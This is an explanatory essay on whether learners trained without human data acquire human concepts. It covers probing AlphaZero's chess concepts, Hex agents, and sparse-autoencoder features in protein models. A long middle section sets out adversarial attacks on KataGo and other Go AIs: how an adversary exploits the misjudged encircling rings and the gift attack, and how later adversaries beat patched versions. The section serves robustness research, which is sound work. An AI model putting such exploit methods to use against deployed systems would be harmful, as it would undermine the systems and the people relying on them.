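Testing whether a learner without human data would form a wide range of human concepts requires more than a chamber with one object in it. Chess is better suited because players have named and analysed its concepts for centuries. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself, without training on any human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues give the worry about human data as a reason for their study (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). Other researchers had found human-like concepts only in networks trained on human-generated data. Those networks also didn't outperform people, so they may have been simple enough to interpret easily. AlphaZero has no human training data and plays better than any person when it combines its network with search. Finding human concepts in it would therefore favour the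 view that models share these concepts because of the world.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and a prediction of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, running 800 simulations before each move in the training games. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually a little better than the network's first guesses. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the final result, which improves the next search. The network starts with random weights, so the earliest games consist of random moves. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each.

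Training through self-play removes text, labels, photographers and human selection of data. Humans still influence the network in two ways, through the input format and the design of the task. Engineers gave the network a separate 8 × 8 grid for each type of piece on each side, so it didn't have to discover that queens and pawns are different. They also used a convolutional design, which combines information from neighbouring squares first. The network had to learn everything else, such as how much a queen is worth and when a king is in danger.

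### Probing for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "has the bishop pair" returns 1 if a player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that rates positions using terms its programmers wrote, such as material, mobility and king safety. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks (one piece attacking two more valuable ones), pins and many features of pawn structure.

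They then used positions from 100,000 recorded human games to train linear probes to recover each concept from AlphaZero's activity. They did this for each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in AlphaZero's training. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. The test therefore relied on human games, even though AlphaZero's training did not.

A layer contains 16,384 numbers, enough for a probe to fit accidental patterns, so a penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

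r² = 1 − Σ(true value − predicted value)² / Σ(true value − average value)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled accuracy in the same way, so a probe that was right 90% of the time would score 0.8.

The study used two controls. Probes trained to predict random numbers tested whether the method could find a "concept" in anything. Probes trained on the raw board gave a baseline for the network's layers. The board already contains all the information about the position, but that information can be hard to use, like the picture in an encrypted photograph. If a probe does better on a layer than on the raw board, the network has made the concept easier to read.

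That improvement can come from the network gathering scattered information into a few numbers rather than working out something difficult. For example, the difference in material between the players is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so an unrestricted linear function could calculate it from the input. The sparse probes could use only a few squares, so they recovered the difference only after the network was trained. The same explanation won't work for a checkmate threat, which depends on how pieces combine.

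### Which concepts appeared, and when

From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after ten layers recovered Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other terms, with an r² above 0.75. Their squared error was therefore less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give. Probes also did well on whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. Accuracy for the checkmate threat kept rising through the layers, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves before any search takes place.

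Other concepts were harder to recover. The probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for threats only moderately well, although it did well on specific threats. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information over too many numbers for a sparse probe to recover. Concepts about pawns made up a disproportionate share of the failures, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. Scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. The limit on the probe's weights may affect pawn concepts most, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece. A low score is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks a concept.

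Some errors did reveal a difference between the programs. The researchers examined the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula doesn't have to account for a capture in progress, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's network has to account for more of the exchange itself.

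The researchers also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of each position. When the only inputs were the number of each type of piece, the fitted weights approached the values beginners learn: about 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The table combines these results with those from the probes and AlphaZero's choice of openings.

| Training steps | What changed |
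|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material began to predict AlphaZero's evaluations |
| 25,000–60,000 | AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts started to become readable, and king safety, threats and mobility began to predict evaluations |
| 64,000 | The r² for Stockfish's total score passed 0.75 |
| 128,000 | That score levelled off, and piece values were close to the conventional ones |

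Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached a similar view by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the main advantage of the version at 64,000 was its understanding of king safety.

Architecture also can't be the full explanation, because most of these concepts were hard to read at the start and became readable as the network trained, though its design stayed the same.

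### Two training runs and five centuries of openings

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run, which began from different random weights, and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. The concepts are therefore unlikely to have depended on the particular starting weights, but the two runs shared a design and a training method, so they aren't independent evidence.

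The runs didn't end up identical, though. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply by moving a knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) or a pawn to a6. Four training runs ended with the following preferences.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

According to chess theory, these replies are roughly equally good. The rules of chess strongly favour some ways of evaluating a position, but they don't determine which of two equally good moves a model will prefer, so that can depend on chance in training. Some human preferences in chess may also be conventions that the rules don't determine.

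If the game determined the order of discovery as well as the concepts, AlphaZero's training might also resemble the history of human play. AlphaZero did learn about material first, as human beginners do, but its openings developed in the opposite direction from human openings. The researchers measured the variety of first moves with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each move. 2^H is the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same variety.

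| Player | Entropy of White's first move | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76–3.02 bits | 7–8 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero began by giving every legal move equal weight and then dropped the bad ones, whereas people at first nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares and gradually accepted alternatives. The data on early human play comes from only 135 recorded games, and AlphaZero's training adds random variation that keeps some weight on every move, so the exact values matter less than the direction in which play changed. People also took a long time to appreciate the Berlin defence, but the AlphaZero training runs that came to prefer it did so soon after mastering the basics.

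This difference is compatible with the world explanation, under which learners will find the same useful concepts but not necessarily in the same order. It also weakens the argument that AlphaZero received human chess knowledge indirectly, because AlphaZero didn't reproduce the habits that people passed on to one another.

### Concepts that people had not found

A probe can find only concepts that researchers choose in advance, so McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts. They could interpret some patterns, such as one that counted how many opposing pieces could move to each square. But most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained, so it is unclear what share of AlphaZero's concepts are human.

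Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that were present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity. To find candidates, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

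where z is the network's activity for a position and the dot means an inner product. They also favoured directions with few non-zero entries. Nobody has to name the concept in advance, so this method avoids the main restriction of probing.

A direction found this way might be a quirk of a few positions, so the researchers filtered the candidates. They first tested whether each concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that version improved on new positions of the same kind. They then tested whether the concept was novel. AlphaZero's activity varied along more independent directions for its own games than for human games, and the researchers kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than the directions from human games.

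Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied further examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

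All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. If every puzzle were equally hard and independent of the others, chance would produce an overall difference this large a few times in a hundred. The evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests because the puzzles weren't fully independent. Several tested the same concept, and each grandmaster answered at least a dozen. There was also no comparison group, since all four studied the examples. They may have learned the particular concepts or something more general, such as that the answer was likely to be a move they would normally dismiss.

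The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls its findings "machine-unique knowledge", but the novelty test supports a narrower description. The test compares games using AlphaZero's own representations, so an idea that players know but rarely use could pass as new.

If the grandmasters did learn new concepts, this suggests that chess contains useful summaries that very different learners can acquire, which supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the hypothesis also holds that people ordinarily use such summaries already, and these players, among the best in the world, apparently didn't use these ones. Schut and colleagues also filtered for teachability, discarding concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, so their study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would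 be unable to learn.

### Presence and use

A probe can find a concept in a network even if the concept doesn't affect what the network does. It might also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a network might represent the fact that many enemy pieces are near the king, and a probe for king safety would succeed even if the network had no broader representation of safety. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. Their predictions of AlphaZero's evaluations have the same limitation, because a concept can predict an evaluation even if the network didn't use it.

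Changing one chess concept to see what happens is difficult because the concepts are tightly connected. For example, if a player can capture the opponent's queen while it is shielding the opponent's king, moving the queen out of danger would also change another concept, because the king would be in check. Researchers can alter the network's activity instead. Schut and colleagues pushed the activity in the direction of a concept to test whether the network used that concept when choosing moves. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes may put a network into a state it would never reach in play, where its behaviour may not mean much.

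Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested both the presence and the use of concepts in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. Players have names for useful patterns, such as the "bridge", in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them and filling either cell connects them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe.

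The researchers studied an AlphaZero-style agent that another researcher had trained to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept and trained linear probes to detect it. As a control, they scrambled the cells in the same way on every board, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They also built 100 positions per concept to test whether the agent used it. For a helpful pattern like the bridge, the agent would win if it answered the opponent's move correctly and lose if it didn't.

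By the end of training, the probes could detect the helpful patterns, and the agent used all of them to win games. The probes were less accurate at detecting "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and the agent wasted moves on these cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that training a system only to win doesn't discourage wasted moves that leave the result unchanged. Recognizing dead cells helps people because it leaves them fewer moves to consider. So a strong player doesn't necessarily need a concept, even if it is exact, provable and useful to people.

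The agent also began to pass the tests of use before the probe results improved. The search found the right moves first, and the network came to represent the patterns later, as it learned to imitate the search. Early success in play therefore doesn't show that the network had the concept, since a search can find a winning reply by trying out moves. The network's first choices without search are better evidence, and these also passed the tests more often as training went on.

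Training on Hex involved one less human contribution than training on chess, where AlphaZero's convolutional design supplied the geometry of the board. The Hex agent received the board as a plain list of cells, without information about which cells touched, but it still learned the layout. Three quarters of the way through training, the cells it represented most similarly were nearly always neighbours on the board.

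Lovering and colleagues didn't show that failing to recognise a pattern caused the agent to misplay it. They also concede that the agent could treat every test of a helpful pattern as a case of stopping the opponent from completing a chain. Even so, detecting a pattern and playing it correctly is stronger evidence of a shared concept than detecting it alone.

### A small world that people made

People invented chess, so AlphaZero's world is a human artifact. The rules divide it into pieces, squares and turns, and they define winning. But nobody decided that a queen should be worth about nine pawns or that leaving the king exposed should lose games. These facts follow from the rules, and people and AlphaZero discovered them separately. For such concepts, the agreement is strong evidence that the source was the game.

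The choice of concepts may make the agreement look broader than it is. Stockfish's programmers kept terms that helped their program win, and a network that learns to win will probably need something similar. The study didn't test concepts that matter to people but that AlphaZero would have no reason to learn, such as whether a combination is beautiful or an opening is old-fashioned.

Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, takes the chess results as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis but admits that chess is "somewhat of a toy example". The number of pieces on each side resembles a natural abstraction because it is a short summary that helps predict a result many moves away. Chess also makes it unusually easy for two learners to find the same summaries, because both see the whole position, the rules never change, and both are trying to win. AlphaZero can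 play as many practice games as its computers allow, so it rarely lacks examples of anything important. Even under these conditions, agreement between AlphaZero and humans in ordinary play may not extend to unusual positions, since strong Go systems can misjudge encircling groups.

Outside games, learners have different senses, see only part of what is happening and pursue different goals. They also have no rulebook to define the objects and the differences between them that matter. The indifference to dead cells in Hex suggests that goals can affect which concepts a learner acquires even when the world is identical, and how closely the vision models described earlier agreed with people also varied with their training objective. AlphaZero shows that a learner can reach many human concepts without human examples when it shares people's rules and aim. It doesn't show how many of those concepts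 a learner would reach if it had to work out for itself which objects and differences matter, or if it didn't share people's goals.

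## Go systems that misjudge encircling groups

AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts without human games, but the tests for those concepts mostly used ordinary positions. Such tests can miss errors that appear in unusual positions. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any person in normal games, but it misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, and people have learned to beat it by exploiting this.

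### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when a player fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

A group's liberties are the empty points next to its stones. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates that a point touching several of the stones counts only once. For example, three stones in an L shape on an otherwise empty part of the board have seven liberties. Adding up the empty points next to each stone gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, but this counts the point in the crook of the L twice because it touches two stones.

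An empty point enclosed by a group is an eye. A group with two separate eyes is "alive", meaning the opponent can't capture it, because a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one with more liberties usually survives.

### The ring attack

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns through self-play and combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

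The researchers looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but couldn't see the network's weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, a new adversary learned to attack rings of stones. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

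The adversary first makes a small living group in an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
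|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

More search helps, but at 10 million visits each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search probably doesn't help more because it uses the network to choose which moves to explore. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will spend little time on moves that would save it.

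Amateurs can beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. The weakness is therefore a general pattern that a person can understand and use, not just a particular sequence of moves.

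### Two ways to count liberties

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a conjectural explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post. He was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right, but he hadn't identified the faulty rule inside the network.

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer can pass information from a point only to its immediate neighbours, so counting the liberties of a large group takes many layers. Wu suggests that the network keeps running totals. At each stone, it adds the liberties there to the total arriving from one direction and passes the result onward. The totals stop growing once they have covered a whole row of stones, but a ring has no end, so the network can add the same liberties again and again.

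Write E(s) for the set of empty points next to stone s. The correct count for a group of eight stones is the number of different points in all these sets together:

L = |E(1) ∪ E(2) ∪ … ∪ E(8)|

In a simplified version of Wu's rule, the count at stone s after t layers is

C(s, t) = |E(s)| + [ |E(s − 1)| + … + |E(s − t)| ] + [ |E(s + 1)| + … + |E(s + t)| ]

The two brackets are the totals arriving from each side. Stones beyond the ends of a row contribute nothing, but in a ring the numbering wraps around, so stone 1 follows stone 8.

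For example, eight black stones, numbered clockwise from 1 to 8, surround one empty point. Twelve points touch the outside of the ring, and White has filled all but two of them, one next to stone 1 and one next to stone 4. The ring has three liberties, but this example leaves out the point in the middle to keep the sums simple, so the correct count is two. The table shows the count at stone 6, which touches neither of these two liberties. For comparison, it also shows a row of eight stones with liberties in the same two places.

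| Layers | Correct count | Running total, row | Running total, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

After eight layers, both liberties have reached stone 6 from each side, so the rule counts each one twice. Every further trip around the ring adds four more to the count. A group that White could capture in a few moves would therefore appear to have many liberties, which fits KataGo's failure to defend its rings.

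KataGo has no trouble with a ring this small. Wu points out that a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, and that such rings are very common because they form eyes. Large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The network would therefore gain little from learning the correct rule, which is more complicated because the network has to track which liberties it has already counted.

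### Evidence for the counting account

The forum poster doubted that this was the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudges, editing the board to break the ring also removes the error, even if the inner group stays surrounded. This is good evidence that the closed ring causes the error, but weaker evidence that the network is miscounting liberties, since counting the same eye several times could also cause the error.

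Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. A later version of KataGo, trained to defend against the attack, differed from the original in a similar way. Those channels are probably involved in the failure, but the comparison doesn't show what they calculate. Researchers could test Wu's account more directly by training probes to read both the correct count and the running total from each layer. If he is right, the running total for a large ring should keep rising through the layers after every liberty has been counted once.

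The failure is more surprising because some of KataGo's inputs were chosen using human knowledge of Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu's paper introducing the program, lists these inputs. Besides the stones, recent moves and rules, the network receives information about liberties, areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing, and ladders, a tactic in which one player chases a group across the board. It also receives a feature based on komi, the points that compensate White for moving second. KataGo learned noticeably more slowly when Wu removed these inputs and two shortcuts for ending games, but the inputs and shortcuts accounted for only a small part of its advantage over earlier programs.

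KataGo therefore can't show that a learner would discover liberties without human help. But its input may still leave it to count the liberties of large groups itself. A similar input to the network in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* doesn't distinguish eight liberties from any larger number. If KataGo's input has a similar limit, a large ring's liberties could stay above it until shortly before capture.

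### The same failure in other Go systems

The adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than people. These rates are low, but an adversary that loses to amateurs would be expected to win almost no games against them. It also chose its moves assuming that its opponent would play like KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits, and other people have successfully used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

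Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on selected positions and found that all three badly misjudged encircling groups. Leela Zero's designers deliberately left liberty counts out of its input, so the failure doesn't depend on humans supplying those counts.

All of these programs follow AlphaZero's method, and those with published designs use convolutional networks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether convolution causes this misjudgment by training a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can combine information from any part of the board. The program learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of top professionals. An adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This result weakens the part of Wu's account that depends on information moving one point at a time, although a transformer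 might learn a similar shortcut.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the likely remaining cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that punishes the mistake. But self-play can't be the only cause, because a network trained on human games also fails this way. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. In tests using 24 of the adversary's games, they reported a 70% probability of a successful attack against the convolutional network and 24% against the one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers.

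Architecture therefore seems to affect how often a network fails, but neither convolution nor self-play is necessary for the failure. A more plausible common cause is that large rings are rare in both human games and self-play. The result also shows that training on human data doesn't guarantee that a network learns human concepts. Strong players know how to count the liberties of a ring, but their games give a network few chances to learn this.

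### Attempts at repair

If rarity is the problem, adding rings to the training games should help. From December 2022, Wu had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions where a ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost nearly all its games. But Wang and colleagues, and then Tseng and colleagues, trained new adversaries against the improved versions.

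Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive method, with nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often new ring attacks beat the repaired programs. The second figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | New attack's win rate |
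|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

The later version had 16 times as much search and faced a different adversary, so the fall from 65% in December to 56% in May doesn't mean that it was safer. At equal search, the newer attack did about twice as well as the older one had. The repairs still made attacks take more compute, and search became a better defence. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

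KataGo learned to resist each attack it trained against but remained vulnerable to slightly different ones. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences subtle and the new attacks no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suggest that what KataGo learned about rings doesn't generalise smoothly between variations.

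The "gift attack" exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from making the capture it needs. The network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so receiving the relevant information doesn't ensure that a network will use it correctly. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but against deeper search it was less effective than the ring attacks.

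### Agreement between models but not with people

The Go programs all treat endangered rings as safe, while people judge them correctly. Different networks may learn the same shortcut because it is easy to learn and nearly always works. The structure of the game can't explain the shared error, because the rules determine how many liberties a ring has and the programs act as if it had more. Human influence doesn't appear to explain it either, since Leela Zero makes the same error even though it learned without human games and doesn't receive liberties as an input.

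Most of the programs copied AlphaZero's design, so they are not fully independent evidence. The transformer is better evidence, since it has a different architecture and learned from its own games. However, the original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, and needed further training to beat it regularly. The programs clearly share a weakness with rings, but they may not all use the same faulty rule.

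Even so, the case weakens a common argument for the world explanation, which is that if separately trained models agree on a concept, they have found something real. Here, several models agree on a judgement that the rules contradict, and comparing them only with one another wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### A difference that ordinary tests would miss

Suppose researchers tested whether a Go network could tell endangered groups from safe ones, using one position from each of 100,000 ordinary games. If large, endangered groups that encircle other stones occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, fewer than 100 of the positions would contain one. A network that misjudged only these groups, and misjudged every one, would score more than 99.9%. The researchers would reasonably conclude that the network shared the human concept, although an opponent could win almost every game by deliberately creating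 such groups.

The probes of AlphaZero's chess concepts have the same limitation. To rule out similar faults in AlphaZero, researchers would have to search for positions where the network and the human definition disagree.

KataGo may also have the right concept but apply it badly, as a person who knows the rule might still miscount. But a person can go back to the definition and check. KataGo's nearest equivalent is search, and it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions before each move. People also learn the definition of a liberty from a sentence or a demonstration, whereas the network has to work out how to count from its inputs and the results of games, so part of the human advantage may come from being taught the rule.

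### Was the natural concept nearly learned?

Several participants in the forum discussion treated the ring failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Go has simple rules and few basic concepts, so if any concept is natural, liberties should be. One commenter replied that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that methods that make networks more robust would probably bring it closer. Another objected that if a corrupted version of a concept is as easy to find as the correct one, it makes little sense to call the correct one natural.

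Both views are partly right. The correct liberty count is the better summary, in Wentworth's sense, across all possible board positions because it predicts more reliably which groups will survive. But a running total would have been almost as good, and easier to compute, for the positions KataGo usually encountered. The correct rule has an advantage only when large rings appear, so a system that rarely encounters them has little incentive to learn it.

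Attempts to fix the flaw give the reply some support. Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of rings improved greatly within two months, from a small number of added games, and was still improving. But changing the shape of the group inside a ring made KataGo vulnerable again, which shouldn't have happened if it had fully learned the concept. The extra training seems to have taught it about many particular kinds of ring, but not a general rule for counting their liberties.

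More varied training might still produce that rule. Tseng and colleagues found that training new adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so a way to generate attacks with less computing would let KataGo learn from many more. Until more varied training does produce the rule, the results support a narrower version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Different learners may find the same useful summary when their experience clearly favours it over simpler alternatives, but they can settle on a simpler one when cases that distinguish the two are rare.

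## Models of proteins, genomes and molecules

People invented the rules of chess and Go, but evolution produced the sequences of proteins, which are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and of the DNA that encodes them. Biologists have spent decades naming the parts of these sequences. Researchers can therefore train a model only on sequences to test whether it finds human categories in something people didn't make.

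The categories could be in the sequences because natural selection leaves traces there. As *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* explains, harmful mutations tend to die out, so over millions of years the parts of a genome that matter change less than the rest. Some parts also change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may survive only alongside a matching change in the other. A model that has to guess a hidden part of a sequence can use both kinds of trace.

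### Extracting and scoring features

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model that learned by filling in hidden amino acids, without labels for structure or function. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer represents an amino acid in its context by the activity of 320 units called neurons.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of each layer. A sparse autoencoder approximates the 320 numbers, x, by a weighted sum:

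x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₀₂₄₀d₁₀₂₄₀

Each d is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, each f is the strength of that feature at a particular amino acid, and b is a constant. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. Training finds them by keeping the sum close to x while a penalty on the f values pushes most of them to zero.

Simon and Zou then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that curators have reviewed. They used 50,000 proteins and 433 annotated concepts, including binding sites, zinc fingers (zinc-containing structures that bind DNA) and the signals that direct a protein to a particular part of the cell. They scored each pair of a feature and a concept by

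F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the fraction of a feature's activating amino acids that have the label. Recall would normally be the fraction of labelled amino acids that activate the feature, but this penalises features that are more specific than the label. One feature was active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. Its precision was therefore 1, but its recall was only 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the feature's recall and F1 to 1.

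The adjusted score shows that a feature can identify recombinases, but not that it represents where the domain begins and ends. The threshold for a match, an F1 above 0.5, is also fairly lenient. A feature with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7 would pass, even though 60% of the amino acids that activate it lack the label.

Each layer has about 22 million combinations of feature, concept and activation threshold, so some would match by chance. Simon and Zou selected matches on half of the proteins and counted only those that also passed on the other half. They split the proteins at random, so closely related proteins could be in both halves, which makes the check less demanding than a test on unfamiliar protein families.

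### Matches in protein models

The table shows the highest number of matches in any layer and the number of concepts matched.

| What was compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in a layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features of ESM-2 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Individual neurons of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse features of ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou report that fewer than 20% of the features across layers have Swiss-Prot labels, but 2,548 is about 25% of 10,240. The figures probably differ because their method counts pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two concepts counts twice.

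For the last row, they scrambled the values within each set of the network's weights and trained new autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds responded to one type of amino acid. The network receives each amino acid's identity as input, so this information passes through even when the weights are scrambled. Whether an amino acid belongs to a binding site depends on its context, and only the trained network yielded features that reflected this. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the matches. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar pattern in ordinary language models, where the features of randomised networks tend to respond to single words or word fragments.

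The 290 concepts without a match are weak evidence that those categories are unique to people, because the network was very small. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared it with a version of ESM-2 that has 3 billion parameters. The larger model's features matched 233 of 476 concepts (49%), while the smaller model's matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. The autoencoders all had 20,480 features, so the larger model didn't match more concepts just by having more features.

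Some features also formed the kind of hierarchy that biologists use. Three of them responded to beta barrels, in which part of a protein rolls up into a tube. One was specific to the barrels of one family of bacterial transport proteins, with an F1 of 0.998, and the other two were more general.

A match doesn't show that the network uses the feature, and the chess probes had the same limitation. Simon and Zou tested whether the network uses its features in one simple case. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and some features respond to this repeating pattern. When the researchers strengthened these features at one glycine, the network gave a higher probability to another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general affected the prediction only at the position where they were strengthened. The network therefore uses the repeating pattern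 in its predictions, but this experiment doesn't show that it uses its features for binding sites.

The matches are good evidence that a learner can reach many of these categories without training on anything biologists wrote. But biologists often reach them by a similar method. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, biologists identify a motif, a short functional pattern, by locating regions with the same function and aligning their sequences to find what they share. Some of the agreement may therefore exist because biologists and ESM-2 both rely on patterns that recur across sequences, and other learners might divide proteins differently.

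Physical measurements provide a more independent check. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes an analysis of attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. In protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Models trained on sequences had therefore learned something about protein shape, which researchers measure by other means.

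### Features that match nothing known

More than 80% of ESM-2's features match nothing in Swiss-Prot, but some of them may still represent concepts familiar to biologists, because the database contains only what curators have found, named and entered. For example, one feature responded to a pattern called the Nudix box, including in a protein where Swiss-Prot had no label for it. Another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix box in that protein, so the label was probably missing from Swiss-Prot.

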